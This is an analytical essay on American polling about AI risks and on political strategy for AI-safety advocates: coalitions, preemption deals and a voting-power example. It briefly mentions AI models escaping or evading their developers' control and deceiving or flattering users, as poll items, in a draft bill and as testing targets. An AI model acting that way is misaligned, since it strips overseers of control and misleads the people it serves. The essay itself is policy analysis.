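At the end of September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. The 73% figure is not directly comparable to YouGov's 45% in April, because YouGov asked about the possibility that AI will end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it could threaten human survival. Someone who expects humanity to survive the threat can still be concerned about it.

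Quinnipiac also polled just after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. Only 2% of its respondents gave no answer, while 18% of YouGov's chose "not sure", so some people who would have stayed undecided in YouGov's poll probably picked a side in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac's figure therefore cannot extend YouGov's series, and it can show a trend only when Quinnipiac asks the same question again.

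Well before those warnings, other pollsters had found majorities who feared that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, in which 53% thought this somewhat or very likely. In mid-September 2026, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes a Politico poll with a similar result, which may be the same one.

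*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026 thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. That is only half the share in the Yahoo survey. Both surveys were about likelihood, so the difference is hard to explain. Registered voters are not the same as all adults, and "destroy humanity" may make some people think of a ruined society rather than extinction. Neither figure is a safe basis for an argument until someone asks both questions of the same people.

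YouGov's long-running question is also ambiguous. A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that when people say how concerned they are, they may be taking into account how probable extinction is or just saying how bad it would be. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million could honestly answer "very concerned" in the second sense. The ambiguity has little effect on the trend, because it was there every time, but it makes 45% a poor estimate of how many Americans expect AI to kill everyone.

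People also seem to fear AI less than some other threats. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction in April 2023, AI ranked fifth by level of concern. In August 2025, YouGov asked Americans to pick up to three causes they thought most likely. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and an asteroid or meteor with 22%. Only 16% picked AI, less than two months after 43% had said they were concerned about it ending the human race. Many of those people must have been more worried about something else.

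Asking people to choose from a list can even reverse which party appears more worried about AI. On this list, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, although liberals are now the more worried group when YouGov asks about AI alone. The likely reason is that more Democrats used a choice on climate change, which 56% of them picked, compared with 12% of Republicans.

YouGov has asked people in Britain to choose from a similar list since 2016, when 5% chose AI. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase...* (2023) reported a jump of ten points after years of little interest, and linked it to the spread of ChatGPT and to experts' warnings about extinction. Growing fear therefore shows up when people choose from a list, but at a much lower level than when they are asked about AI alone.

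The hardest test of public concern is an open question, with no list of risks to choose from. When British adults were asked this way about causes of human extinction, about 9% named AI. American answers about AI's dangers are similar. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which drew on more than 10,000 people, found that two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave in their own words were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that nobody controls or regulates it enough.

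| What people had to do | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether they were concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, US, Sept 2026 |
| Rate how likely AI was to destroy humanity | 53% said somewhat or very likely | Yahoo News, US, Oct 2025, in SmarterArticles |
| Say whether they were concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% | YouGov, US, Apr 2026 |
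| Say whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain, US voters, May–June 2026 |
| Pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list | 16% picked AI | YouGov, US, Aug 2025 |
| Name causes of extinction without help | About 9% named AI | British adults |

If a safety group needs voters to accept a law someone else has proposed, the higher figures are relevant, because voters will hear about the risk before they judge the law. The lowest figures are a better guide if the group needs voters to raise extinction with a candidate unprompted. Jain's poll also suggests that few would do so. Only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and it was missing from the choices of almost everyone who thought extinction was likely.

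### Misuse and loss of control

Safety advocates warn about more than extinction. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it. Safety advocates work on both dangers, so the result is less discouraging for them than it may seem. It suggests that more people will understand why a terrorist should be kept from getting help with a biological weapon than why a model should be kept from escaping its developer. But the first option is broad enough to include fraud and political propaganda, and some of the 52% surely had those in mind.

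Poll results on loss of control depend on how drastic the wording is. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025), 85% of 1,509 adults were at least somewhat concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use". In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 80% were concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making". In the Yahoo News survey, 63% thought it likely that AI would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it, a scenario closer to what safety advocates fear.

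Safety advocates can use the milder wordings as a popular slogan, but that slogan may attract people who want something else. Someone who worries about a lack of human oversight may be thinking of an insurer that lets software reject claims. Requiring a person to approve every rejection would satisfy them but do nothing about a frontier model that its developer can't shut down.

Material from the Seismic Foundation, an organisation that studies public attitudes to AI, does not support the claim that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Some people who want safety advocates to talk less about extinction credit these figures to Seismic's surveys and say that concern has collapsed. In July 2025 Seismic announced the results of one survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, and a single survey can't measure a change over two years. If the 36%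 is from that survey, the 67% must be from another poll, with its own wording and sample.

Seismic's next survey doesn't supply the missing comparison either. It covered only Sweden, where Seismic worked with the think tank Futurion. Futurion (2026) asked Swedes whether they expected AI to make various social problems better or worse over five years. The report found Swedes gloomier than people in the five countries Seismic surveyed in 2025, but this doesn't show a change over time. Asking whether AI will worsen crime or unemployment also doesn't measure whether people fear losing control of it.

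Fear of extinction, a related risk, did decline in YouGov's polling, but it fell by only about a fifth and had recovered most of that loss by the summer of 2025. The Seismic claim implies a drop of nearly half. Safety advocates have no good reason to change their message because of the 67% and 36% figures.

### Jobs

Most Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 70% said this was likely, as did 64% in a YouGov poll a few days later. CBS News found in September that people were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about losing jobs to it.

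Far fewer people expect to lose their own jobs. YouGov asks workers whether they are concerned that AI will cost them their job or reduce their hours or pay. The share who said they were was 35% in July 2023, 35% in March 2024, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026. Few series in the field have changed so little. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* describes this survey as one of the few that allow a comparison over time, since most pollsters ask about automation only once.

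Gallup found a larger change than YouGov did. In September 2026, 27% of workers feared becoming obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The two pollsters could both be right, because YouGov counts people who expect shorter hours or a pay cut along with those who expect to be out of work. A shift from mild to severe worry might therefore raise Gallup's figure but not YouGov's. Some of the rise may also have come after YouGov's last poll, in April. Gallup's result suggests that workers' fear for their own jobs may be growing, but so far only Gallup has found this.

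Workers' expectations for their own industry have swung more widely. In August 2024, 48% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry. That share fell to 31% by June 2025 and rose to 41% by April 2026. In the April poll, 74% of adults said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or pay to AI. If that changes, worry about jobs could grow a great deal, and unions would benefit from it more directly than safety advocates would.

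### Data centres and children

In a 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre built near them. Among polls on extinction, only those with the most general wording have found such large majorities. But the Gallup result doesn't prove that data centres frighten more people than deepfakes do, because people can oppose a building project without much emotion, and they are used to objecting to whatever a company wants to build near their homes. Data centres differ from other AI worries in that the neighbours have a clear demand, which is to stop the project.

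In August 2025, 45% of Americans told YouGov that AI had already had a negative effect on the youngest generations, while 26% said the effect had been positive. In a separate YouGov survey, 79% were concerned about the effects of technology in general on children's development. Parents may well have been thinking of phones and social media, and child-safety groups can draw on a worry that is much older than chatbots.

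In the same survey, 41% were concerned that *a technology* would end the human race, slightly fewer than the 45% who fear that AI will. The first share ought to be well above the second, because "a technology" includes nuclear weapons as well as AI. People answering extinction polls react to the wording rather than reason from the general case to the particular one, and "AI" seems to alarm them more than "technology" does.

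### How the risks rank

YouGov's poll of April 2026 allows the most direct comparison, because it used the same scale for 15 harms and for extinction.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 80% |
| Political propaganda | 56% | 74% |
| Erosion of personal privacy | 54% | 81% |
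| Manipulation of human behaviour | 53% | 80% |
| More powerful surveillance states | 52% | 75% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Mental health problems | 43% | 72% |
| The end of the human race | 18% | 45% |

Each person rated only ten of the 15 harms, so each harm received about 730 answers and has a margin of error of nearly five points. The order of neighbouring rows therefore means little. The gap between deepfakes and jobs is large enough to be reliable, at least among people who are very concerned, and the gap between extinction and every other harm is very large.

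Misinformation ranks at or near the top of almost every poll that includes it. In Clearer Thinking's study of 16 worries, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, while most of the others were close together. In YouGov's survey on technology, 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 76% about government surveillance. Swedes were most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment. The order that best fits all of these polls puts misinformation first, with privacy close behind, then manipulation and surveillance, then jobs and dangerous weapons, and extinction last.

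The public shares more of safety advocates' concerns than the figure for extinction suggests. About as many people worry about dangerous weapons, one of the advocates' main concerns, as about job losses. Oversight also ranks near the top, although the term covers more than loss of control. Extinction is the only one of these risks that safety advocates raise alone, and about 18% of the public firmly agrees with them about it.

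The polls conflict most over jobs. In an August 2025 YouGov poll on what AI had already affected, 58% said its effect on job security was negative, the worst result of 17 areas, compared with 49% for news and the media. Eight months later, jobs ranked eleventh of the 15 harms by the share of people who were very concerned. Jobs seem to rank high when people judge AI's effect on the country and lower when they say what alarms them personally.

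Worries about data centres and AI's effects on children are harder to rank, because pollsters seldom list them alongside deepfakes or extinction. A survey that made people choose among all of these would be more useful to the coalition's members than another poll of how many people are concerned. At present, each member can cite a poll in which a large majority shares its particular worry.

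## Why might rising concern weaken safety advocates?

Most public worries about AI have little to do with human extinction, and Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks this will weaken safety advocates. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, published in autumn 2025, Leicht argued that as voters come to care about AI, larger groups that understand the technology less well will take over the debate, and both safety advocates and accelerationists will become marginal in their own coalitions. Leicht wants a federal law on frontier safety but doubts that public alarm will produce one. His argument is about salience more than concern, since it holds only if voters act on their worries or politicians expect them to.

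### When the audience joins the fight

Leicht grants that worry about AI helps safety advocates against accelerationists, because a worried public wants regulation and safety rules are a form of it. But he thinks the quarrel between these two small camps, which dominated the fight over SB 1047, will matter less and less to AI policy as a whole. Politicians respond to the effects of AI that voters notice, and in late 2025 those were threats to jobs and children. Safety advocates could therefore beat the accelerationists and still have less influence than before.

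In his 1960 book *The Semi-Sovereign People*, the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on how far the audience becomes involved, as summarised in adambrown.info's *Schattschneider*. A side that is losing in private therefore has a reason to involve the public, which is roughly what some safety advocates did when their private efforts began to fail. But the public has disputes of its own, and in the chapter *The Displacement of Conflicts*, Schattschneider (1960) argued that outcomes depend on which of many possible conflicts becomes dominant. Each conflict can divide the same people differently. If the main dispute becomes workers against technology companies, a safety advocate who wants AI built carefully and an accelerationist who wants it built fast may find themselves on the same side.

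One could object that AI does not yet matter much to voters. Pew's measure of concern has been level since 2023, and few voters in Jain's poll gave AI priority. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, answered that once AI matters to voters they stop calling it AI, and that it will appear in polls as worry about jobs, inequality or "tech oligarchy". His claim is plausible but hard to test, because worry about jobs could rise for many other reasons.

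Events in 2026 further weakened his claim that frontier safety had no obvious way of becoming politically important. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift afterwards among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Congress took notice too.

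Leicht accepted much of this in an August 2026 interview, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*. He said that cyber risk was frightening senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who got involved after banks contacted his department. But he thought this had happened without voters' involvement, and that the resulting policy was too narrowly suited to cyber risk. Defenders who get a model early can fix their software before attackers get it, but nobody can protect a population from a new pathogen in the same way. Mythos therefore showed that alarmed officials could move safety up the agenda quickly, without the public campaigning that Leicht opposes.

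### Agreement on what to block

Leicht thinks the defeat of the moratorium in July 2025 is a poor guide to how the coalition will behave when it has to draft a law, because the moratorium threatened state laws that each member valued. A labour organisation has no particular reason to support a bill on jobs and frontier risk if it can get one on jobs alone. By April 2026, Leicht thought these divisions were already appearing in the coalition, although its members' worried language hid most of them (*Seductive Salience*).

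People who call for a "pause" on AI can want very different things. In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht pointed out that people who fear for their jobs mainly want to stop companies from deploying AI everywhere. A developer could obey a rule against deployment by keeping its models in-house and using them to build better ones. For someone worried about loss of control, this might be worse than the present situation, because the most dangerous systems would be out of public view. Opponents of data centres want a pause in construction. All these people could campaign together for a pause, and a legislator could satisfy most of them without restricting frontier training.

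However, groups do not need the same aims to support each other's clauses. Legislators often trade votes, and a union loses nothing if a jobs bill also requires companies to test models for help with biological weapons. Different aims become a problem only when supporting another group's clause requires a group to give something up, so this step of Leicht's argument depends on the next one. He also undervalues blocking, since a coalition that can only block preemption still protects the state laws that safety advocates have won.

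The larger groups may also be slower to mobilise than he fears. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a cross-country study, tested political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made people less willing to take part in political action. Unions might therefore gain sympathisers but few activists. Opposition to data centres is probably different, since hundreds of local groups have already organised against them.

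### How negotiators lose a clause

Some safety advocates hope to be junior partners in campaigns on other AI issues. When Congress writes a child-safety law, they could add a clause strengthening CAISI, the federal government's centre for testing AI models. When it writes a jobs law, they could ask for more openness about how developers work. Leicht replies that any provision is at risk if nobody powerful will defend it. If a child-safety bill were close to passing and industry offered to drop its opposition in exchange for removing the CAISI clause, the child-safety groups would have to risk their own bill to keep it. Leicht sees little reason to think they would.

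Leicht believes spending by opponents makes this worse. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, would struggle to defeat a popular bill to protect children, because money has much less influence once voters care about a subject. But it could still get clauses removed that voters have never heard of. It could also tell congressional offices that it had $100 million to spend on attack ads, then name the safety groups it hoped they weren't meeting. Leicht imagined that child-safety groups and unions might then decide that working with safety advocates attracted lobbyists who would otherwise leave them alone, and exclude the advocates from planning calls. He acknowledged that none of this was happening yet.

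Safety advocates can respond to their opponents' political spending with their own. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes two super PACs, one for each party, and a nonprofit, Public First, to which Anthropic announced a $20 million gift. Leicht thinks such funds can rescue some politicians but not all, and that many legislators would rather keep AI money out of their races altogether, whoever might win. Attacks can also backfire. Leicht was puzzled that Leading the Future publicly targeted Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI, since the attack put Bores on national television.

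The safety clause may not always be the first to go, because lobbyists focus on removing whatever costs their clients most, and some safety clauses cost very little. Most frontier developers already write safety plans of the kind SB 53 requires, so they would gain almost nothing by deleting a federal version. Leicht's argument is strongest for demands such as outside audits and tests before release, which are expensive for companies and unfamiliar to voters. Safety advocates might therefore keep a clause in every bill, but only clauses that require what companies already do.

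### A weighted-voting example

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) introduced a game-theoretic measure of how much a small member matters to a group that must reach a threshold. If members join in support of a bill one at a time, the member that brings the total up to the threshold is pivotal. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orderings in which it is pivotal.

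Suppose a bill needs 51 units of support, where a unit might be one legislator whom a group can persuade. The child-safety groups, the unions and the safety advocates can join the coalition in six orders.

| Child-safety groups | Unions | Safety advocates | Who can pass the bill | Safety advocates' index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 10 | Only all three together | 1/3 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | The two allies, with or without safety advocates | 0 |
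| 42 | 42 | 10 | Any two of the three | 1/3 |
| 51 | 51 | 10 | Either ally alone | 0 |

With weights of 25, 20 and 10, no two groups together reach the required 51, so the last group to join is always pivotal. Safety advocates join last in two of the six possible orderings, which gives them an index of 1/3. The child-safety groups and unions also have an index of 1/3 each, although each has at least twice the advocates' weight.

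Then public concern doubles the unions' strength to 40 units and raises the child-safety groups to the same level. Together they have 80 units and can pass the bill without the safety advocates. Either group with only the safety advocates has 50, one short of what the bill needs. Safety advocates are no longer pivotal in any ordering, and each ally scores 1/2. This is a simple case of what Leicht fears, because safety advocates have no voting power left even though they still have all their supporters.

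But if each ally grows by two more units, to 42, either can reach 52 with the safety advocates' help. Any two members can then pass a bill, so whoever joins second is pivotal. Safety advocates join second in two of the six orderings, so their index returns to 1/3. If the allies grow until each can pass a bill alone, the safety advocates' index falls to zero again.

When safety advocates have 10 units and their two allies are equally large, nothing can pass while each ally has 20 or fewer. Safety advocates score 1/3 when each ally has 21 to 25, zero from 26 to 40, 1/3 from 41 to 50, and zero from 51 upwards. Allies' growth can therefore take away a small member's power or restore it, depending on where the threshold lies.

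The index has a general formula that also covers larger groups. A member's index is the sum of *s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*! over every set of other members that would go from losing to winning if the member joined, where *s* is the number of members in the set and *n* is the number overall. (The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 6.) In the third case, safety advocates complete a majority by joining either ally alone. Each of these two sets adds 1/6, which again gives 1/3.

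Safety advocates score 1/3 in both the first and third cases, but only in the first can they stop the bill by walking away. In the third, the other two groups could pass it without them, so safety advocates have power only if those groups quarrel and one of them needs another partner. Shapley and Shubik noticed that when two large interests are equal in size, small ones have more power for each unit they hold, and they suspected that this situation would be highly unstable. In this example, unions and child-safety groups could end their dependence on safety advocates by settling their differences.

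Real councils have produced equally odd results. Between 1958 and 1972, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Under one rule, a decision needed 12 votes. Every other country had two or four votes, so their votes could never total exactly 11, and Luxembourg's could never change the result. When more countries applied to join, *Admission of European Free Trade Association states to the European Community* calculated that enlargement would increase Luxembourg's voting power and reduce every other member's.

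*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) argues that the country had influence even when its index was zero. It worked closely with Belgium and the Netherlands, and if the three agreed on a position first and cast their five votes together, Luxembourg's index rose from zero to 0.10. Its prime minister, Pierre Werner, also mediated when France boycotted the council in 1965. Safety advocates could use similar methods. They could agree on joint demands with other small groups before approaching the unions, or become the people rival allies trust to draft a compromise.

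The index leaves out much of what decides a real negotiation. It treats all orderings as equally likely, whatever the members want, although a union may be far more willing to work with child-safety groups than with a campaign against superintelligence. It ignores expertise, which lets a small group write the clause that everyone else votes on. It also omits side deals, such as a promise to support a union's bill next year. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) object in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* that such measures can't capture the power to set the agenda. In Congress, committee chairs and party leaders have a great deal of that power.

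Leicht's worry about hostile money doesn't fit the usual model, in which adding a member can never make a winning group lose. Suppose two allies have 30 units of support each and can pass a bill together. Safety advocates add 10 but attract a super PAC that frightens away 20, so the three-member group has 50 and fails. It would then make sense for even allies who like the safety advocates to leave them out.

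Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, explains that a coalition's members can be thought of as joining in order of enthusiasm, so the pivotal member is the least keen of those whose support the bill needs. That member gets the concessions. A safety group that rushes to endorse every bill regulating AI will seldom be pivotal. Leicht warns that safety advocates could confirm a reputation for favouring any regulation. That reputation would make it harder for them to win concessions.

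An index of power also doesn't measure whether a group is better off. Before concern rose, the three groups might have had 20, 15 and 10 units, 45 in total, and passed nothing. A group may gain more from a small share of a winning coalition than from a large share of a losing one. Suppose, hypothetically, that when concern is low, a federal AI bill has a 10% chance of passing and a frontier clause has a 60% chance of surviving in it. The clause then has a 6% chance of becoming law. If rising concern lifts the bill's chance of passing to 50% but cuts the clause's chance of surviving to 20%, the clause has a 10% chance of becoming law. Safety advocates gain whenever the bill's chance of passing rises by a larger factor than their clause's chance of surviving falls.

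One weakness of this reply to Leicht is that it assumes losing the clause does no harm. If the bill also overrides state laws such as SB 53, safety advocates are worse off when it passes without their clause. In the invented example, the chance of that outcome rises from 4% to 40%. Being a minor partner is therefore a good bet only when a bill adds rules without preempting state laws in exchange.

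### The case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht advised safety advocates against trying to build a constituency of their own. His first reason is that a popular movement can't revise its demands as quickly as specialists can. He compares the British campaign to leave the European Union, which united people with very different grievances behind one policy and could not easily redirect them to another. Safety advocates also have no visible measure of whether the risk of extinction is falling, whereas a road-safety campaign can move from seat belts to speed limits and point each time to the number of deaths.

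Movements are more flexible than this suggests. Nigel Farage, a leading figure in the campaign to leave the EU, later built a large following for another party, mostly around immigration. Specialists could also handle the details while a movement supplies general pressure. Leicht answers that vague pressure lets politicians satisfy people who want "AI regulation" with a law that does nothing about frontier risk. He is probably right that the public would not notice the difference, since large majorities in the polls favoured rules without anyone specifying which.

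He also fears that a safety movement would have to recruit people through worries about work, inequality, the environment or big technology companies, and that these recruits might take it over. Humans First turned from AI risk to data centres within months of opening. Other such groups are likely to drift the same way, because a protest against a data centre draws a crowd more easily than one about model testing. PauseAI has kept the same aim since 2023, but it has stayed small.

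Leicht's third warning is about astroturfing. He thinks the opposition to the 2025 moratorium impressed senators because it looked spontaneous, and that they would have discounted it if safety funders had spent the previous year organising conservatives. He argues that politicians care little about the 5,000 people who join a campaign except as a sign of something bigger, and that they are no longer a reliable sign if a funder recruited them. Some Trump allies have since dismissed Humans First for this reason. The damage is limited, though, because politicians who distrust a letter can still look at polls by Pew and Annenberg, which invite participants at random.

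Finally, a movement's worst moments could harm the experts. Leicht notes that radical activists sometimes help moderates in the same cause, but mainly when the public can tell them apart. That is difficult when safety groups often share funders and friends. He prefers narrow organisations with their own constituencies, and admires Encode for combining youth advocacy with laws against sexual images of children. But his own objection applies here too, because opponents could also call narrow groups astroturf if safety funders set up a dozen of them, for artists, parents and workers, to give frontier policy some political cover.

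### Quiet politics

Leicht's preference for experts over crowds has some support in research on business lobbying. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that companies tend to get their way on technical subjects that voters ignore, because politicians defer to managers' expertise and lobbyists can settle matters out of public view. Once voters care, politicians have to consider public opinion, and companies lose much of that advantage.

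Leicht made a similar point in *The Devil You Know* about the technology investors and executives who support President Trump. According to Leicht, they can ask for policies that few voters care about, but on more prominent issues they have to fight or bargain with groups that have more influence. Cryptocurrency suited them well because hardly anyone else cared what happened to it. The same used to be true of AI, but more people are starting to care about it.

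On this reasoning, rising salience should weaken the AI industry, but it also weakens safety advocates somewhat, because they won their early gains by much the same quiet methods. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that frontier rules need a precision that popular politics can't provide, because heavy-handed rules may just push companies to use their most capable models internally. His example is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Safety advocates had helped interest the two politicians in AI risk, but he considers the resulting bill unsound and thinks it has almost no chance of passing. He would rather see both sides use their political spending to keep such issues out of campaigns while they work out a compromise.

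Culpepper's findings can also be used to argue against this plan. Companies do best in quiet politics, so a safety group that helps keep frontier regulation out of public view is choosing conditions that favour industry. Leicht replies that safety advocates are better placed than a few poor charities facing the tobacco industry, because they have well-funded researchers, contacts in Washington and the prospect of a much angrier public later on, which should persuade companies to settle early. But the threat of public anger is credible only if somebody can carry it out. Leicht wants safety advocates to benefit from a populist backlash without organising it, so they could not decide when it happens or what the public demands.

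He also admits that delaying public debate raises a democratic problem, which he says keeps him up at night. He argues that elected representatives may try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result. This would be more convincing if he were asking only for patience, but paying to steer politicians away from a subject makes it harder for voters to learn that there is a problem to judge. Most Americans already tell pollsters that the government has done too little.

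### The preemption deal

Leicht has in mind a compromise in which advocates get a strong but narrow federal law on frontier safety in exchange for overriding some state AI laws. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, published a version of this compromise in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* shortly before Leicht's essay. Ball believes that having many state AI laws could hold back the technology, and that ordinary liability law already gives people a remedy when AI harms them.

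Ball's draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), would apply to any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. Such a company would have to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. Listed causes include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a model that evades its developer's control. In the plan, the company would have to state what would make it stop training or deploying a model, and how it handles risks from models that it uses only internally. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the law.

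Developers of language models for children would separately have to publish a document describing how they intend their models to behave, with an annex on how they protect minors. The same duty would apply to language model developers with at least 25 million monthly American users if minors might use their products.

In return, for three years states could not impose new obligations on how developers build, test or release AI in four areas. They could still regulate how schools, employers or doctors use AI, and could still apply their general consumer protection and civil rights laws. The federal duties would remain after the ban on state laws expired.

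| Group | What it would gain | What it would lose for three years |
|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | Permanent federal duty to publish plans for catastrophic risk | New state rules requiring developers to disclose safety assessments |
| Child-safety groups | Published account of how large developers protect minors | New state rules for developers on self-harm, compulsive use and other mental health risks |
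| Civil-rights groups | Nothing comparable | New state rules for developers on algorithmic discrimination |
| Consumer groups | Published account of how widely used models should behave | New state rules for developers on algorithmic pricing |

Leicht thought Ball's offer was too small, because safety advocates already had SB 53 and a federal copy of it would not be worth the damage to their alliances. He wanted at least light testing before release, or some basic regulation of frontier companies as organisations. He also insisted that the safety rules be narrower than the preemption, because accelerationists would lose interest if safety advocates added clauses to please their allies.

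That condition would fall mainly on the allies. Most of the state laws in Ball's four areas matter chiefly to them, so safety advocates would be getting a frontier law partly by giving up other groups' protections. Leicht knew how this would look. He advised starting in private, with the less committed organisations, while those closest to the coalition voiced mild reservations in public and quietly told congressional offices that they would not fight the bill. If the talks failed and became known, he wrote, it would hurt safety advocates within their coalition. Success might hurt them too, because a later Congress could weaken the new law, and they would then need help from the groups whose protections they had given away.

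He considers this risk worth taking because he expects allies to abandon safety clauses anyway. The deal therefore makes sense mainly to someone who already shares his view of the coalition. Safety advocates who trust their allies would gain less from it and risk more.

A good safety law can include other provisions whose harms outweigh its benefits. Bullock wrote in July 2026 that the Great American AI Act contained the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far, but he judged that the bill as written would do more harm than good because it would override state AI laws so broadly.

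Waiting might also bring better terms. Leicht himself observed in January 2026 that Democrats in Congress had little reason to hurry, because they could probably pass any law then on offer in the next Congress too, and get more credit for it. But models improve quickly, and he expected the debate to become angrier after the midterms. He foresaw a short opening for legislation after the new Congress meets in January 2027, before presidential candidates start using AI against each other.

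Safety advocates may not have to offer preemption of state laws to get a federal law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) looked at past cases and found that Congress does not usually override state laws on a new technology without replacing them with federal rules. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, suggests that instead of striking one grand bargain, Congress should override narrow categories of state law over several years, as problems appear. Safety advocates and their allies would then not lose everything at once. But the federal rules that replace state laws need not be about frontier AI. Leicht predicted that accelerationists would attach preemption to a child-safety bill, which Democrats would find hard to oppose in an election year. Safety advocates could then lose SB 53, California's frontier AI law, without having negotiated.

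By January 2026 he also recommended building frontier policy into the clauses that voters care about, which would protect it without a separate deal. A child-safety law could require companies to test whether their models deceive or flatter users, instead of only checking ages. Negotiators couldn't remove those tests without badly weakening the protection for children, so child-safety groups would have to defend them. This approach avoids betraying anyone, but it works only where the two aims overlap. Testing a chatbot for teenagers would reveal something about deception in general, but nothing about a more capable model that the company hasn't released.

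## Why might rising concern strengthen safety advocates?

Alex McCoy ran the progressive wing of Humans First before the group declared itself conservative. While still there, he told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. Leicht fears that powerful allies would let a safety clause be dropped, but McCoy thinks safety advocates without a constituency won't get a clause at all. He sees their reluctance to organise as a kind of "anti-politics".

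McCoy also doesn't believe safety advocates can ever match the industry's money and connections, so he wants them to ally with people who have other kinds of power, such as votes. On the industry side, Leading the Future had by spring 2026 reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. Anthropic's gifts have since narrowed the financial gap, but it is awkward for advocates to take money from a company that would have to obey the laws they want to pass.

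McCoy expects the people AI has already hurt to fight hardest, and doubts that talk of extinction will bring hundreds to a protest. Attendance so far supports him. In March 2026, a San Francisco march called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. By contrast, Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) reports that Seattle residents sent their city council more than 96,000 emails before it paused data-centre building. Sending an email takes much less effort than marching, but the gap is still very large.

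John Sherman reaches a similar conclusion. He worked in television and video in Baltimore and knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 TIME article by Yudkowsky. Extinction is still his main worry, but he thinks safety advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination". He imagines a family in Ohio whose father is uneasy about AI at his office. A company is building a data centre behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is asking ChatGPT. Sherman would have neighbours talk to that family about AI, because he thinks specialists sound like strangers speaking another language.

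McCoy's argument can succeed even if the allies never worry about extinction, because they only have to support a safety clause in return for something they want. Sherman's argument requires more evidence because it depends on people changing their minds.

Safety advocates may benefit from organising before a crisis. Social Change Lab staff argue in *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025) that disasters mostly amplify movements that already exist. They cite the Chernobyl accident, which mobilised the anti-nuclear movement. If an AI disaster made voters demand action within weeks, a safety group without members or allies would have little time to find them.

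Even the people best known for expert argument have turned to the public. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spent decades treating mass persuasion as a distraction. Soares has since toured to promote their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and spoke at the San Francisco march. In February 2026, they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, getting a hearing from a politician with a national following without toning down their message. But a hearing doesn't guarantee a workable law, and Leicht has a low opinion of the bill Sanders went on to propose.

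### Merging causes or trading support

Safety advocates could merge with other causes into one movement with a single explanation of what is wrong. McCoy, who leans this way, calls worries about jobs, children and surveillance "symptoms" of a few unaccountable billionaires gaining too much power. He thinks people who fear extinction are looking at the same problem from another angle.

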